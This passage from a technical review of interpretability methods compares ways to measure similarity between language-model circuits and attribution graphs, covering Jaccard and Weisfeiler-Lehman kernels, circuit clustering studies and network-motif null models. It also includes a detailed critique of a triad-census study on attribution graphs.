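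*Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification* (2025), which compares neighbourhoods in other kinds of networks, describes edit distance as relatively strict and adapts a *Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel* instead. This kernel starts with the labels on the nodes. In each round, every node gets a new label made from its own current label and those of its neighbours, so after *h* rounds a label describes everything within *h* steps. The similarity adds up the matches over all rounds:

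*k*(*G*, *G*′) = Σ<sub>*i*=0..*h*</sub> Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> *c*<sub>*i*</sub>(*G*, ℓ) · *c*<sub>*i*</sub>(*G*′, ℓ)

where *c*<sub>*i*</sub>(*G*, ℓ) is the number of nodes in *G* with label ℓ after round *i*. Treating edges as two-way, the Dallas and Oakland graphs start with two labels in common. After one round only "capital" still matches, because "say a capital" now has a different neighbour in each graph. After two rounds nothing matches. The total is 3, compared with 15 when either graph is compared with itself, so the normalised similarity is 0.2.

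*KEA Explain* (2025), which uses this kernel to study hallucinations, gives the kernel's running time as proportional to *hm*, where *m* is the total number of edges. This is fast, but the standard version ignores edge weights. *Interpretable Graph-Level Anomaly Detection via Contrast with Normal Prototypes* (2026) describes a variant that accepts numerical node features and weighted edges. The standard version also changes a node's label completely if a single neighbour differs. In a pruned attribution graph a node may have a hundred neighbours, so hardly any labels would match after one round.

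| Measure | Original labels | Role labels | Ignores | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard on nodes | 0.25 | 1 | All edges | Very low |
| Jaccard on edges | 0.14 | 1 | Weights and signs | Very low |
| Cosine, equal weights | 0.25 | 1 | Overall scale | Very low |
| Graph edit distance | 3 changes | 0 changes | Weights, in its basic form | Very high for large graphs |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman, two rounds | 0.20 | 1 | Weights, in its standard form | Low |

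The labels matter much more here than the choice of measure. Arora and colleagues found clusters that keep "Dallas Texas" and "Los Angeles California" apart. These clusters would produce scores like those in the left column for any two states.

Interpretability researchers who use kernels have tended to choose coarse labels. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) compares circuits across tasks, keeping only the strongest edges and labelling nodes by layer, token and type of component. One of its kernels compares graphs by their counts of small connection patterns. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) applies a Weisfeiler-Lehman-style kernel to the features of a sparse autoencoder (a close relative of the transcoder). It labels nodes by how often tokens occur together, in broad bands, rather than by the tokens themselves. Both of the larger clustering studies rely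 mainly on sets of components or edges.

### Circuit families within one task

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model solves one task the same way on every prompt. The task is indirect object identification, a standard test in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary".

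Their tracing method, ACC++, looks for the causes of attention, which attribution graphs leave out because they hold attention patterns fixed. How much an attention head at position *d* reads from position *s* depends on a score, **x**<sub>*d*</sub><sup>T</sup>Ω**x**<sub>*s*</sub>. Here **x**<sub>*d*</sub> and **x**<sub>*s*</sub> are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and Ω is a matrix built from the head's weights. A singular value decomposition splits Ω into simple terms:

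**x**<sub>*d*</sub><sup>T</sup>Ω**x**<sub>*s*</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> σ<sub>*k*</sub> (**x**<sub>*d*</sub> · **u**<sub>*k*</sub>)(**v**<sub>*k*</sub> · **x**<sub>*s*</sub>)

Each *k* works like a separate channel into the head. The score rises when the vector at *d* points along **u**<sub>*k*</sub> and the vector at *s* points along **v**<sub>*k*</sub>. Earlier heads and MLP layers add to these vectors, so ACC++ can estimate how much each contributed through each channel. It removes contributions, largest first, until the head's attention falls below a threshold, and the removed contributions become the edges of the circuit. The trace starts from components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards.

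The nodes of the resulting graph are attention heads and MLP layers, and each edge records its channel, identified by the index of a singular vector. ACC++ needs one run of the original model and no transcoder. However, it doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer's output. Franco and colleagues also set the threshold by a rule of thumb for each model and dataset.

They wrote 15 wordings of the task, with openings such as "Then", "While" and "After the lunch", and combined each with two name orders. In ABBA order the sentence mentions the recipient before the giver, as in the example above, and in BABA order it does the reverse. They used 100 prompts for each combination, or 3,000 in total. They ran these on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M (a small open research model) and Gemma-2-2B, and traced a circuit for each prompt the model answered correctly. Each trace took 5–10 seconds on ordinary processors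 for the two small models and about a minute on a GPU for Gemma.

Franco and colleagues compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the Jaccard similarity. They then applied average-linkage clustering, which starts with every circuit in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average. This produces a tree, which a researcher can cut at any height.

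The researchers tried describing a circuit by its nodes, by its edges, and by its combinations of an edge and a singular vector. GPT-2 Small has 156 possible nodes, 10,296 possible edges and 658,944 possible combinations. The most detailed description gave the sharpest clusters, which makes sense because two prompts can use the same pair of heads but pass different information between them. But the researchers judged sharpness by how well the known wordings and name orders separated, so they were more likely to choose a description whose clusters match the templates.

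The clusters differed by model. GPT-2 Small's circuits split by name order into one ABBA cluster and one BABA cluster. Pythia-160M is similar in size and design, but its circuits formed a larger number of small clusters that followed wording. Gemma-2-2B's circuits tended to split by name order, but the boundary was blurred and several clusters mixed both name orders and wordings.

The trees show which circuits merge first, but they can make small differences look large. The February 2026 version of the paper gives average distances between circuits from the same template, divided by the average distance over all prompts. A value of 1 means that circuits from the same template are no closer together than average.

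| Model | Same name order (ABBA / BABA) | Same wording (mean of 15, and range) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.94 (0.85–0.99) |
| Pythia-160M | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.89 (0.78–0.92) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.97 (0.94–0.99) |

By these figures, two GPT-2 circuits with different name orders are on average only about 6% further apart than two with the same order. GPT-2 circuits with the same wording are slightly closer together than those with the same name order, which does not fit well with the newest version's statement that its two clusters have no clear substructure by wording. The split by name order may still be real, since a small but consistent difference can produce a clean tree. But the two families overlap heavily, and circuits within each one vary a lot.

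### Representative circuits

To summarise a family, Franco and colleagues pick the member with the smallest total distance to the others:

*ĉ* = argmin<sub>*c* ∈ *C*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *d*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>, *c*)

where *C* is the set of circuits in the family and *d* is the Jaccard distance. They call this the *representative circuit*. It comes from an actual prompt, whereas an average over the family could contain a combination of edges that no prompt uses. Its total distance to the family is also at most twice that of the best possible summary. The drawback is that it includes whatever is peculiar to its own prompt, and if the family is loose, even the most central member may be far from most of the others.

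The Jaccard distance can miss differences between circuits, as the representatives of GPT-2's two families show. Franco and colleagues added up the signals entering each head in each circuit and took the cosine similarity of the totals. Head 9 in layer 9, which earlier work had identified as copying the right name to the output, appears in both circuits, so comparing them by their nodes alone would count it as a match. But the signals it receives at the position where it acts have a negative cosine similarity.

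The opposite mistake also occurs. The signals entering head 2 in layer 3 of the BABA circuit closely resemble those entering head 7 in layer 4 of the ABBA circuit. The two heads may be doing the same job, but any comparison based on component identity treats them as different. This is the same problem as in the Texas and California example, and adding singular vectors to the edges does not solve it.

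The researchers then used a language model to describe the signals. On the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as the second item in a parallel pair. A matching signal at the final "to" leads head 9 in layer 9 to attend to "Kelly". This cue wouldn't work on an ABBA prompt, where the recipient comes first, and the circuit there appears to rely on more general cues about repeated structure. This plausibly explains why GPT-2's circuits differ by name order, but it rests on automatic descriptions and one circuit per family. Franco and colleagues call such interpretations suggestive.

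For Pythia, the representatives for "working at the" and "commuting to the" matched almost head for head, but other pairs of wordings had only weakly similar signals. The clusters don't show which kind of difference separates two families.

The newest version adds prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, run on the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits grouped first by template structure, then by language. The average distance between two languages' circuits also rose with the linguistic distance between the languages, with correlations of 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for ancestry. But the correlations rest on only six language pairs, and Spanish and Portuguese share many words as well as much of their grammar, so they can't separate the influence of shared vocabulary from that of shared grammar.

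### When one circuit covers two mechanisms

Most methods for finding circuits score every edge on each prompt, average the scores over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring edges. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) examines what this averaging does when the model uses more than one mechanism across the prompts in a dataset.

They used four tasks: indirect object identification, addition, completing a repeated sequence of names, and *entity binding*, where the model reads which object is in which box and has to recall the contents of one of them. Their circuits consist of the top 5% of edges between heads and MLP layers. They measured faithfulness as

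*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, *G* is the full model, *C* is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 matches the full model, and a score below 0 is worse than having no circuit.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single circuit found on an even mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Circuits found on only one of the tasks transferred poorly to the other. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. Poor transfer between two circuits therefore may not mean that their tasks need different circuits.

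The mixed circuit mostly combined edges from the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tested with their main scoring method, integrated-gradients edge attribution. With a cruder gradient method, they found it in seven of nine. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively performed only one task.

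Merging attribution graphs across prompts can produce a graph that scores well on faithfulness but contains two unrelated mechanisms, so a high score alone isn't enough to show that the prompts share a mechanism.

Two mechanisms may be hard to notice when both belong to the same nominal task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, which changed such things as the number of names, the sentence structure or whether people had names or letters. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related ones. A circuit *C*<sub>*i*</sub> failed to transfer to variant *j* if its shortfall against that variant's own circuit,

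Δ<sub>*i*→*j*</sub> = *f*(*C*<sub>*j*</sub>, *D*<sub>*j*</sub>) − *f*(*C*<sub>*i*</sub>, *D*<sub>*j*</sub>)

was larger than the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts *D*. The median noise level was 5.6 percentage points.

Of the 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. All nine sequence-completion pairs transferred in both directions, but only 3 of the 21 indirect-object pairs did. The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction include the pairing of names with letters in all three models and three pairs of entity-binding prompts that asked about boxes at different places in the list.

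The one-way results are hard to interpret. Rai and colleagues point out that one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Some circuits are also poor, and a poor circuit will fail on other variants even if the model handles them all the same way. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on lists of three boxes scored 0.41 on its own test prompts, while the circuit found on lists of eight scored 1.55 on those same prompts.

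The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the study's best evidence of different mechanisms within a task, but some of these failures are marginal. In one entity-binding pair on Qwen, the shortfall was 30.1 points in one direction but only 5.9 in the other, where the noise level was 5.3.

### What edge overlap predicts

Because Rai and colleagues measured both transfer and edge overlap, their results help calibrate the Jaccard similarity. Two random circuits of this size would have a similarity of 0.026, while circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had 0.58. So in practice "the same circuit" means a similarity of roughly 0.6, because sampling different prompts is enough to change many of the edges.

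The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction had a median similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Overlap somewhat distinguishes the pairs that failed both ways from the rest, but it doesn't distinguish one-way from two-way transfer.

There are also clear exceptions. On Llama, the circuits for sums in digits ("10 + 50 =") and for sums in words had a similarity of 0.35, lower than six of the seven hardest pairs. Yet each circuit scored at least 0.90 on the other's prompts. Perhaps the model has several redundant routes to the answer, and each circuit contains enough of them. Whatever the reason, low overlap between two graphs is weak evidence that they represent different mechanisms.

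Qwen's entity-binding circuits are also hard to group because they changed gradually as the queried box moved down a list of eight. Circuits for neighbouring positions had similarities of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and last positions had a similarity of 0.41. On prompts about the last position, the first position's circuit scored 0.27, compared with 0.93 for the last position's own circuit. The two ends of the list are clearly different, but clustering algorithms will draw a boundary between them even though its location is somewhat arbitrary.

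### Clustering prompts before finding circuits

Rai and colleagues propose to split a dataset into groups first and then find a circuit for each group. Their procedure, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each prompt, without averaging.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score, and record them as a list of ones and zeros.
3. Compress these lists, which have from about ten thousand to a million entries, to 20 numbers using principal component analysis.
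4. Divide the prompts into *K* clusters with k-means.
5. Run an ordinary circuit-finding method on each cluster.

K-means uses straight-line distance. For lists of ones and zeros, the square of that distance is the number of edges that appear in only one of the two prompts' graphs, so it resembles Jaccard distance without the correction for size. In the researchers' trials, Jaccard distance on the lists gave better-separated clusters than cosine distance on the original scores.

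On mixtures of different tasks, they chose *K* with the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in random data. DCD-Cluster produced 7 clusters for GPT-2 Small, 7 for Qwen and 11 for Llama, and every cluster contained prompts from only one task. On GPT-2, each cluster's circuit was faithful on its own task and had close to zero faithfulness on nearly all prompts from the other task. Circuits from random splits of the same sizes worked about equally well on all prompts.

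Within a task, the gap statistic gave too many clusters, typically ten when there were two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues set *K* to the true number of variants. DCD-Cluster did not use labels showing which variant each prompt came from, but in an open-ended search the number of variants would also be unknown.

Even with this help, the results were mixed. The clusters separated the variants well for the seven hardest pairs, with all of the indirect-object prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts falling into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% by chance. But when the researchers found circuits for these clusters, only four of the seven pairs showed a clear block pattern, in which different circuits covered different variants, and one more showed a weaker pattern. Random splits produced a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster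 had no consistent advantage over random splits.

Four against two is a small difference on seven cases, and several of those cases involve the same variants. The method seems useful for separating very different mechanisms, but there is little evidence so far that it can find subtler divisions. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

### Computation or surface wording

The tasks could separate this cleanly even if the clusters don't reflect how the model computes its answers. Addition problems and sentences about Mary and John share hardly any words, so grouping the prompts by vocabulary would separate them too. Grouping by text alone would be a much harder baseline to beat than random splits, and it would show how much information the circuits add beyond the text.

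Some results suggest that the clusters reflect more than wording. DCD-Cluster didn't separate entity-binding prompts that used commas from those that used full stops, even though it was set to form two clusters. Franco and colleagues' multilingual circuits grouped by template structure before language, although prompts in different languages share few words.

GPT-2's split by name order is perhaps the best-supported case, because both studies found it, using different tracing methods. DCD-Cluster also put most ABBA prompts in one cluster and most BABA prompts in another on GPT-2, but not on Qwen or Llama. Rai and colleagues' transfer scores add causal evidence. On BABA prompts, GPT-2's ABBA circuit scored 0.52, against 0.85 for the BABA circuit. On ABBA prompts, the BABA circuit scored 0.55, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59. Ablating edges one by one, instead of estimating their effects from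 gradients, gave the same asymmetry. The two families do differ, but "two mechanisms" may overstate the difference, because the BABA circuit handles both kinds of prompt reasonably well.

Other clusters look more superficial. On Llama, DCD-Cluster perfectly separated sums written in digits from sums written in words, although the circuit for each format also works on the other format's prompts. Processing different tokens could by itself produce different edges. This is still, in a sense, a difference in computation, but it lies in how the model processes the question rather than in how it adds.

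A single distance over the whole graph mixes these parts together. One could instead compare only the edges near the output, where differences in how the model reads the prompt should matter less. This would be harder with attribution graphs, because their late features are often specific to an answer. Rai et al. and Franco et al. avoid that difficulty by using the model's own components as nodes. Head 9 in layer 9 is the same head on every prompt, so they don't need to decide which nodes match, and their clusters can't be artifacts of a transcoder that splits one concept into several features.

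But heads and MLP layers take part in many different computations. The same heads might well retrieve Austin on one prompt and Sacramento on another, which would give the two prompts similar component graphs but very different feature graphs. The circuit families found so far therefore don't show that attribution graphs would form families too. With a dictionary of hundreds of thousands of features, most edges would appear on very few prompts, so nearly all pairs of graphs would have a Jaccard similarity close to zero. A researcher would have to group the features first, and the clusters of graphs would depend on those groups.

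## Counting small connection patterns against random graphs

Searches for unlabelled motifs avoid having to match features, since "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin" and "Oakland" → "California" → "say Sacramento" both count as a chain of three nodes. But any graph with many edges contains many small patterns, so a count means little without a rough estimate of how many would occur by chance. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "by chance" should mean.

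### The method from biology

Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) introduced the usual method in *Network Motifs*, where they applied it to networks of genes, neurons, food webs, electronic circuits and web pages. The method starts by counting connection patterns. Two nodes can have no edge between them, an edge in one direction, or edges in both directions (a *two-way edge*). Ignoring which node is which, three nodes can form 16 patterns, from no edges to three two-way edges. A *triad census* counts how many sets of three nodes in a graph form each pattern. Milo and colleagues used the 13 patterns that connect all three nodes.

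The researcher then needs a *null model*, a recipe for random graphs to compare with the real one. Milo and colleagues kept the number of incoming and outgoing edges at every node (its *degrees*) and randomised the rest. Otherwise a gene that regulates hundreds of others would make many patterns look unusually common just because it has so many edges. The standard procedure, called rewiring, picks two edges U → V and X → Y, replaces them with U → Y and X → V unless either new edge already exists, and repeats this thousands of times. When Milo and colleagues tested patterns of *n* nodes, they also preserved the number of times each pattern of *n* − 1 nodes appeared. For three-node patterns, the random graphs therefore have as many two-way edges as the real one.

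The last step compares the real count with the random ones using a *Z-score*:

*Z* = (*N*<sub>real</sub> − mean of *N*<sub>random</sub>) / (standard deviation of *N*<sub>random</sub>)

Milo and colleagues found 40 feedforward loops in the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli*, which has 424 nodes and 519 edges. A thousand random versions of the network had 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, which gives a Z-score of about 10. They counted a pattern as a motif if fewer than 1% of the random graphs contained it at least as often as the real network did, and if it appeared at least four times in the real network with separate sets of nodes.

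Feedforward loops were also motifs in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and in one class of electronic chip, but they were rarer than expected in food webs. Milo and colleagues suggested that motifs reflect the process that produced a network, and that feedforward loops may be useful for processing information. The statistics alone can't establish this. Bloem and de Rooij (2019), in *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression*, point out that all motif analysis uses the hypothesis test only as a heuristic. Rejecting the null model shows that the graph is unlike the random graphs, but it isn't direct evidence for any particular pattern.

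Z-scores also tend to grow with the size of the network, so they can't be compared directly between a small graph and a large one. Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, dealt with this by introducing the *significance profile*, which divides each pattern's Z-score by the length of the whole list:

*SP*<sub>*i*</sub> = *Z*<sub>*i*</sub> / √(Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *Z*<sub>*j*</sub>²)

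The profile keeps only the relative sizes of the z-scores, so scores of 20, −10 and −20 in one network and 2, −1 and −2 in another both give 0.67, −0.33 and −0.67. Milo and colleagues used these profiles to sort biological, technological and social networks into a few "superfamilies".

### The circuit-motifs study

In February 2026 Michael J. Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, applied this method to attribution graphs with a tool called circuit-motifs. This is the most direct attempt so far to count unlabelled motifs in attribution graphs. He described it in the forum post that LessWrong's filter for AI-written text rejected. The code is open, and Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) recommended the tool to Neuronpedia's users as a community project in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, but they did not assess its results.

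Kenney took 99 graphs from Neuronpedia and sorted them into nine categories: arithmetic, code, creative writing, factual recall, multi-hop reasoning, multilingual prompts, logical reasoning, safety and uncategorised. The graphs had 24 to 433 nodes and 82 to 31,265 edges. He ran a full triad census on each graph and compared the results with those from 1,000 rewired versions. He says the rewiring preserved every node's degrees and kept all edges pointing from earlier layers to later ones.

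| Patterns | Number of patterns | Possible without cycles? | Kenney's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loop | 1 | Yes | More common than in the random graphs in 100% of graphs, mean Z +25.7 |
| Chain (A → B → C) | 1 | Yes | More common in 97%, mean Z +19.8 |
| Fork (one node to two) and fan-in (two nodes to one) | 2 | Yes | No overall figures |
| One one-way edge, or no edges | 2 | Yes | No overall figures |
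| Three-node cycle | 1 | No | Less common in 98% |
| One two-way edge and one or two one-way edges | 5 | No | Less common in 99–100%, mean Z −15 to −17 |
| Two or three two-way edges | 3 | No | Less common in 64–94% |
| One two-way edge and an unconnected node | 1 | No | No overall figures |

The highest Z-score for feedforward loops was 63.5. Kenney concluded that the tool had recovered the structure Lindsey and colleagues had noticed by eye, and that this structure was much stronger than expected from the graphs' node degrees and lack of cycles.

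The feedforward loop's raw Z-score rose steeply with the number of edges (a rank correlation of 0.86), but its score in the significance profiles had almost no correlation with edge count (−0.02). Profiles for the same Dallas-type prompt were similar across Claude Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, with cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.91. Profiles also changed somewhat with the pruning threshold and the type of transcoder.

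Kenney then averaged the profiles within each task category. Every pair of categories had a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.998. He shuffled the category labels 10,000 times, corrected for the 36 comparisons, and found no pair more alike than chance would produce. But when he compared the Z-scores one pattern at a time, 11 of the 16 patterns differed significantly between categories. Creative-writing graphs had the weakest excess of feedforward loops and code graphs had the most extreme raw scores, though Kenney doesn't consider these differences robust because the categories are coarse and small.

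### The Dallas graph, loop by loop

Kenney ranked the loops in the graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" by edge weight and read the labels on some of the strongest to see what the loops do. He describes three stages.

In layers 1 and 2, three loops process the input. The strongest loop in the graph, with a weight of 46.3, starts at the token "state" and reaches a layer 2 feature both directly and through a layer 1 feature. Two others do the same for "capital of" (22.0) and "Dallas" (11.3). A weaker loop (6.8), which Kenney calls the critical reasoning step, then connects an "Austin/Texas" feature in layer 10 to "say Austin" features in layers 15 and 16.

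The last stage involves a "say a capital" feature in layer 14. In one loop (17.1), this feature raises a general "capital" feature in layer 16 through layer 15 but lowers it directly. In another (14.2), it raises "Austin" features both directly and indirectly. Kenney interprets this as a competition in which the general response partly suppresses itself and the specific answer wins.

The account is plausible, and its middle step agrees with the earlier manual analysis. But it depends mostly on the feature labels, since every loop has the same shape and only the labels distinguish reading the word "state" from retrieving Austin. The three loops that Kenney places at the start, including the strongest in the graph, mainly process words in the prompt. The loop with the negative shortcut has two routes that push in opposite directions, so it is not a *coherent* feedforward loop, the kind Lindsey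 and colleagues identified. The census ignores signs and counts both kinds together.

Kenney compared this graph with one for "How do I make a bomb?", which the model answered with "I", the start of a refusal. That graph had 69 nodes and 876 edges. Some of its strongest loops led from "make" to features such as "creating weapons", and features for refusal converged on a node in layer 10 labelled "Assistant after unpleasant content". The Z-score for chains was 7.9, compared with 19.4 in the Dallas graph, and Kenney suggests that the refusal relies more on parallel evidence and less on long sequences of steps. However, this compares raw Z-scores from graphs of different sizes, which the significance profile was meant to avoid.

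### The random graphs must have contained cycles

An attribution graph has no directed cycles because influence only runs forward through the model. A two-way edge is a cycle of two nodes, so only six of the 16 patterns can occur: no edges, one edge, the fork, the fan-in, the chain and the feedforward loop. The other ten have a count of zero in every attribution graph.

If the random graphs had also been acyclic, none of the 1,000 would have contained those ten patterns. The mean and standard deviation of each pattern's count would both be zero, so its Z-score would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A score of −15 requires the pattern's mean count in the random graphs to be 15 times the standard deviation. So the random graphs can't all have met the constraint Kenney describes. Perhaps the program rewired edges without checking their direction, or prevented edges to earlier layers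 but allowed them in both directions within a layer.

The result for chains points the same way. Wegner (2014), in *Motif Conservation Laws for the Configuration Model*, showed that degree-preserving rewiring ties the counts of different patterns together. Suppose a node has *I* incoming edges and *O* outgoing ones. It is then the middle of *I* × *O* two-step paths. In an acyclic graph, each of these paths either has a direct edge from its first node to its last, which makes a feedforward loop, or lacks one, which makes a chain. Adding up over all nodes gives

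chains + feedforward loops = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *I*<sub>*i*</sub>*O*<sub>*i*</sub>

The right-hand side depends only on the degrees, so it is the same in the real graph and in every acyclic rewiring of it. Each extra feedforward loop therefore means one chain fewer. The two patterns would have Z-scores of equal size and opposite sign, so they could never both be more common than expected. In the bomb graph, the score of +19.0 for feedforward loops would require −19.0 for chains, but Kenney reports +7.9.

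Cycles in the random graphs would explain why both scores were positive. Cycles and two-way edges created by rewiring use up some of the two-step paths, leaving fewer for chains and feedforward loops. An acyclic graph loses none, so its combined total of chains and feedforward loops is the largest that its degrees permit. That total will look high for any attribution graph compared with random graphs that contain cycles, even if the attribution graph's edges were placed at random in the forward direction.

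### How many loops to expect

Acyclicity increases the count of feedforward loops the most. Six of the eight ways to direct a triangle's edges give a feedforward loop, and the other two give a cycle. Itzkovitz and Alon, in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, derive the same three-to-one ratio for networks where edges depend on distance but have no preferred direction. They also note that if all edges must point one way, the feedforward loop is the only closed three-node pattern left. So an acyclic graph will have, on average, a third more feedforward loops than a graph with the same number of triangles and random edge directions.

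In a dense graph the gap is wider, because random rewiring also creates many two-way edges. The bomb graph's 69 nodes form 2,346 pairs, and its 876 edges connect 37% of them. By comparison, the *E. coli* network's edges could connect at most 0.6% of its pairs. The 69 nodes also form 52,394 sets of three. If the 876 edges fell on pairs at random and all pointed forward, the expected number of feedforward loops would be about

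52,394 × 0.373³ ≈ 2,730

If the same number of edges could point either way, with two-way edges allowed, an edge would run from any given node to any other with probability 0.187. Each set of three nodes can form a feedforward loop in six ways, each of which needs three edges to be present and the three reverse edges to be absent. The expected number is then

52,394 × 6 × 0.187³ × 0.813³ ≈ 1,100

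The standard deviation in this second case is roughly 75. A random acyclic graph of this size, with no structure beyond its direction, would therefore score about +22 against random graphs that ignore direction. Kenney's score for the real graph is +19.0.

The agreement is partly luck, since this calculation fixes only the numbers of nodes and edges, whereas Kenney's rewiring also preserved each node's degrees. But acyclicity alone could produce a score of this size, so the mean of 25.7 isn't evidence that the model favours feedforward loops. Attribution graphs may still have an excess of them. Rerunning the census with strictly forward rewiring would show how much of the excess remains, and should be easy because the code is open.

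### What the comparison between tasks can show

The task profiles have the same problem. Kenney gives mean Z-scores for seven patterns: the feedforward loop, the chain and five that include a two-way edge, which are impossible in an attribution graph. The five impossible patterns account for about 55% of the squared length of this list of means. Every attribution graph scores strongly negative on them, so any two profiles will look alike even before the graphs' own structure is considered. High similarities such as 0.90 are therefore unsurprising, as is the similarity between models.

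Only six of the 16 patterns can occur in the graphs, so at least five of the 11 that differed between tasks can't. The real count for an impossible pattern is always zero, so its Z-score comes entirely from the random graphs. A difference between code and creative writing on such a pattern must reflect the size, density or degrees of the graphs, and a longer prompt could produce it.

Kenney's shuffling test also checked whether any two categories were more alike than random groups of the same graphs. Checking whether they were less alike would have been more useful, because that is what we would expect if tasks had their own wiring. He does mention that random groups were closer to the overall average than the real categories were. This could reflect some difference between tasks, but differences in graph size could have the same effect. The 99 graphs average only 11 per category and come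 from whatever prompts Neuronpedia's users happened to save. The study doesn't establish whether unlabelled wiring varies with the task.

### The dispute over null models in biology

Biologists had a similar argument two decades earlier. Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, objected that Milo's random graphs left out known constraints on how the networks form. In *C. elegans*, for example, neighbouring neurons are more likely to connect than distant ones. If A is near B and B is near C, A is probably also near C, so triangles will be common even if they serve no function. Rewiring without regard to distance removes this effect from the random graphs, so the real network appears to have unusually many triangles.

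They demonstrated this with a toy network of 900 nodes on a 30-by-30 grid, in which the chance of an edge fell with distance. The rule for placing edges did not favour any pattern, but compared with 2,000 degree-preserving rewirings, the network had significantly more feedforward loops and more of the two four-node patterns that Milo and colleagues had found in the worm. It also reproduced the worm's profile of three-node patterns reasonably well.

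Their other example is closer to attribution graphs. They grew networks one node at a time, with each new node more likely to connect to nodes that already had many edges. When all edges ran from older nodes to newer ones, which rules out cycles, feedforward loops were always significantly over-represented. When edge directions were random, they were significantly under-represented. The same growth rule could make it look as if evolution had favoured feedforward loops or avoided them, depending on the edge directions.

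Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to comment on "network motifs"* (2004). According to a second-hand summary by Pythagorean in the Physics Forums thread *Coevolution of spatial and synaptic distribution of neurons in C elegans*, they answered that evolution also selected the positions of the neurons, so those positions don't explain the motifs away. This is a fair point about causes, but it changes the claim, because selection for short wiring could produce triangles merely as a by-product.

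Itzkovitz and Alon, both members of the group, then worked out which motifs would appear if connections depended only on the distance between nodes. They agreed that networks with local connections have motifs. In a large enough network of this kind, every pattern with at least as many edges as nodes becomes a motif when compared with degree-preserving random graphs. But the *C. elegans* network did not match this model in detail. If connections have no preferred direction, there should be one three-node cycle for every three feedforward loops. The full *C. elegans* network had one for every 22, and there were no such cycles among its strong connections.

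A model with a strong preferred direction, such as from sensory neurons in the head towards motor neurons, came much closer to matching the full network. But it could not account for the two-way connections, and it failed when applied to the strong connections. Itzkovitz and Alon concluded that geometry doesn't fully explain the worm's motifs. Their results also support part of the criticism, because adding direction to the null model explained some of the patterns that had looked surprising.

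Later work built more known constraints into the random graphs. The PyPI package *neuromotifs* generates random networks from the geometry of neurons in the neocortex and compares their three-node pattern counts with those of the real network. Adding constraints doesn't always overturn the earlier result. *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models* (2020) used random graphs that also reproduced the distribution of two-step paths and triangles in the *E. coli* and yeast gene networks, and its tests of other motifs agreed with Milo's. However, *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* (2020) argues that the standard tests rest on implicit assumptions that don't always hold, which makes it hard to tell real motifs from spurious ones.

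### A better null model for attribution graphs

Attribution graphs also have a geometry, which is known exactly because every feature node has a layer and a token position. Features at the same position can influence each other directly through the residual stream, but influence between positions has to pass through attention. Edges are therefore probably concentrated among nodes at the same position and between the few positions that attention connects on a given prompt. This would produce extra triangles for the same reason that local wiring does in the worm.

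*A Path Already Walked* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission about borrowing methods from network neuroscience, proposes that null models for transformer graphs should preserve the architecture, density, degrees and order of layers. It reports no experiments, but it proposes rejecting the claim that motif profiles group fine-tuned models by behaviour if the profiles "collapse under calibrated nulls".

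The choice of random-graph model matters even for simple statistics. In *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks*, Solé and Rodríguez-Caso (2010) compared four ways of randomising acyclic graphs and found that conclusions about how the degrees of connected nodes are related depended on which properties the method preserved. They also warn that the usual degree-preserving comparison can be inadequate for small or highly connected networks. Attribution graphs are often both small and highly connected.

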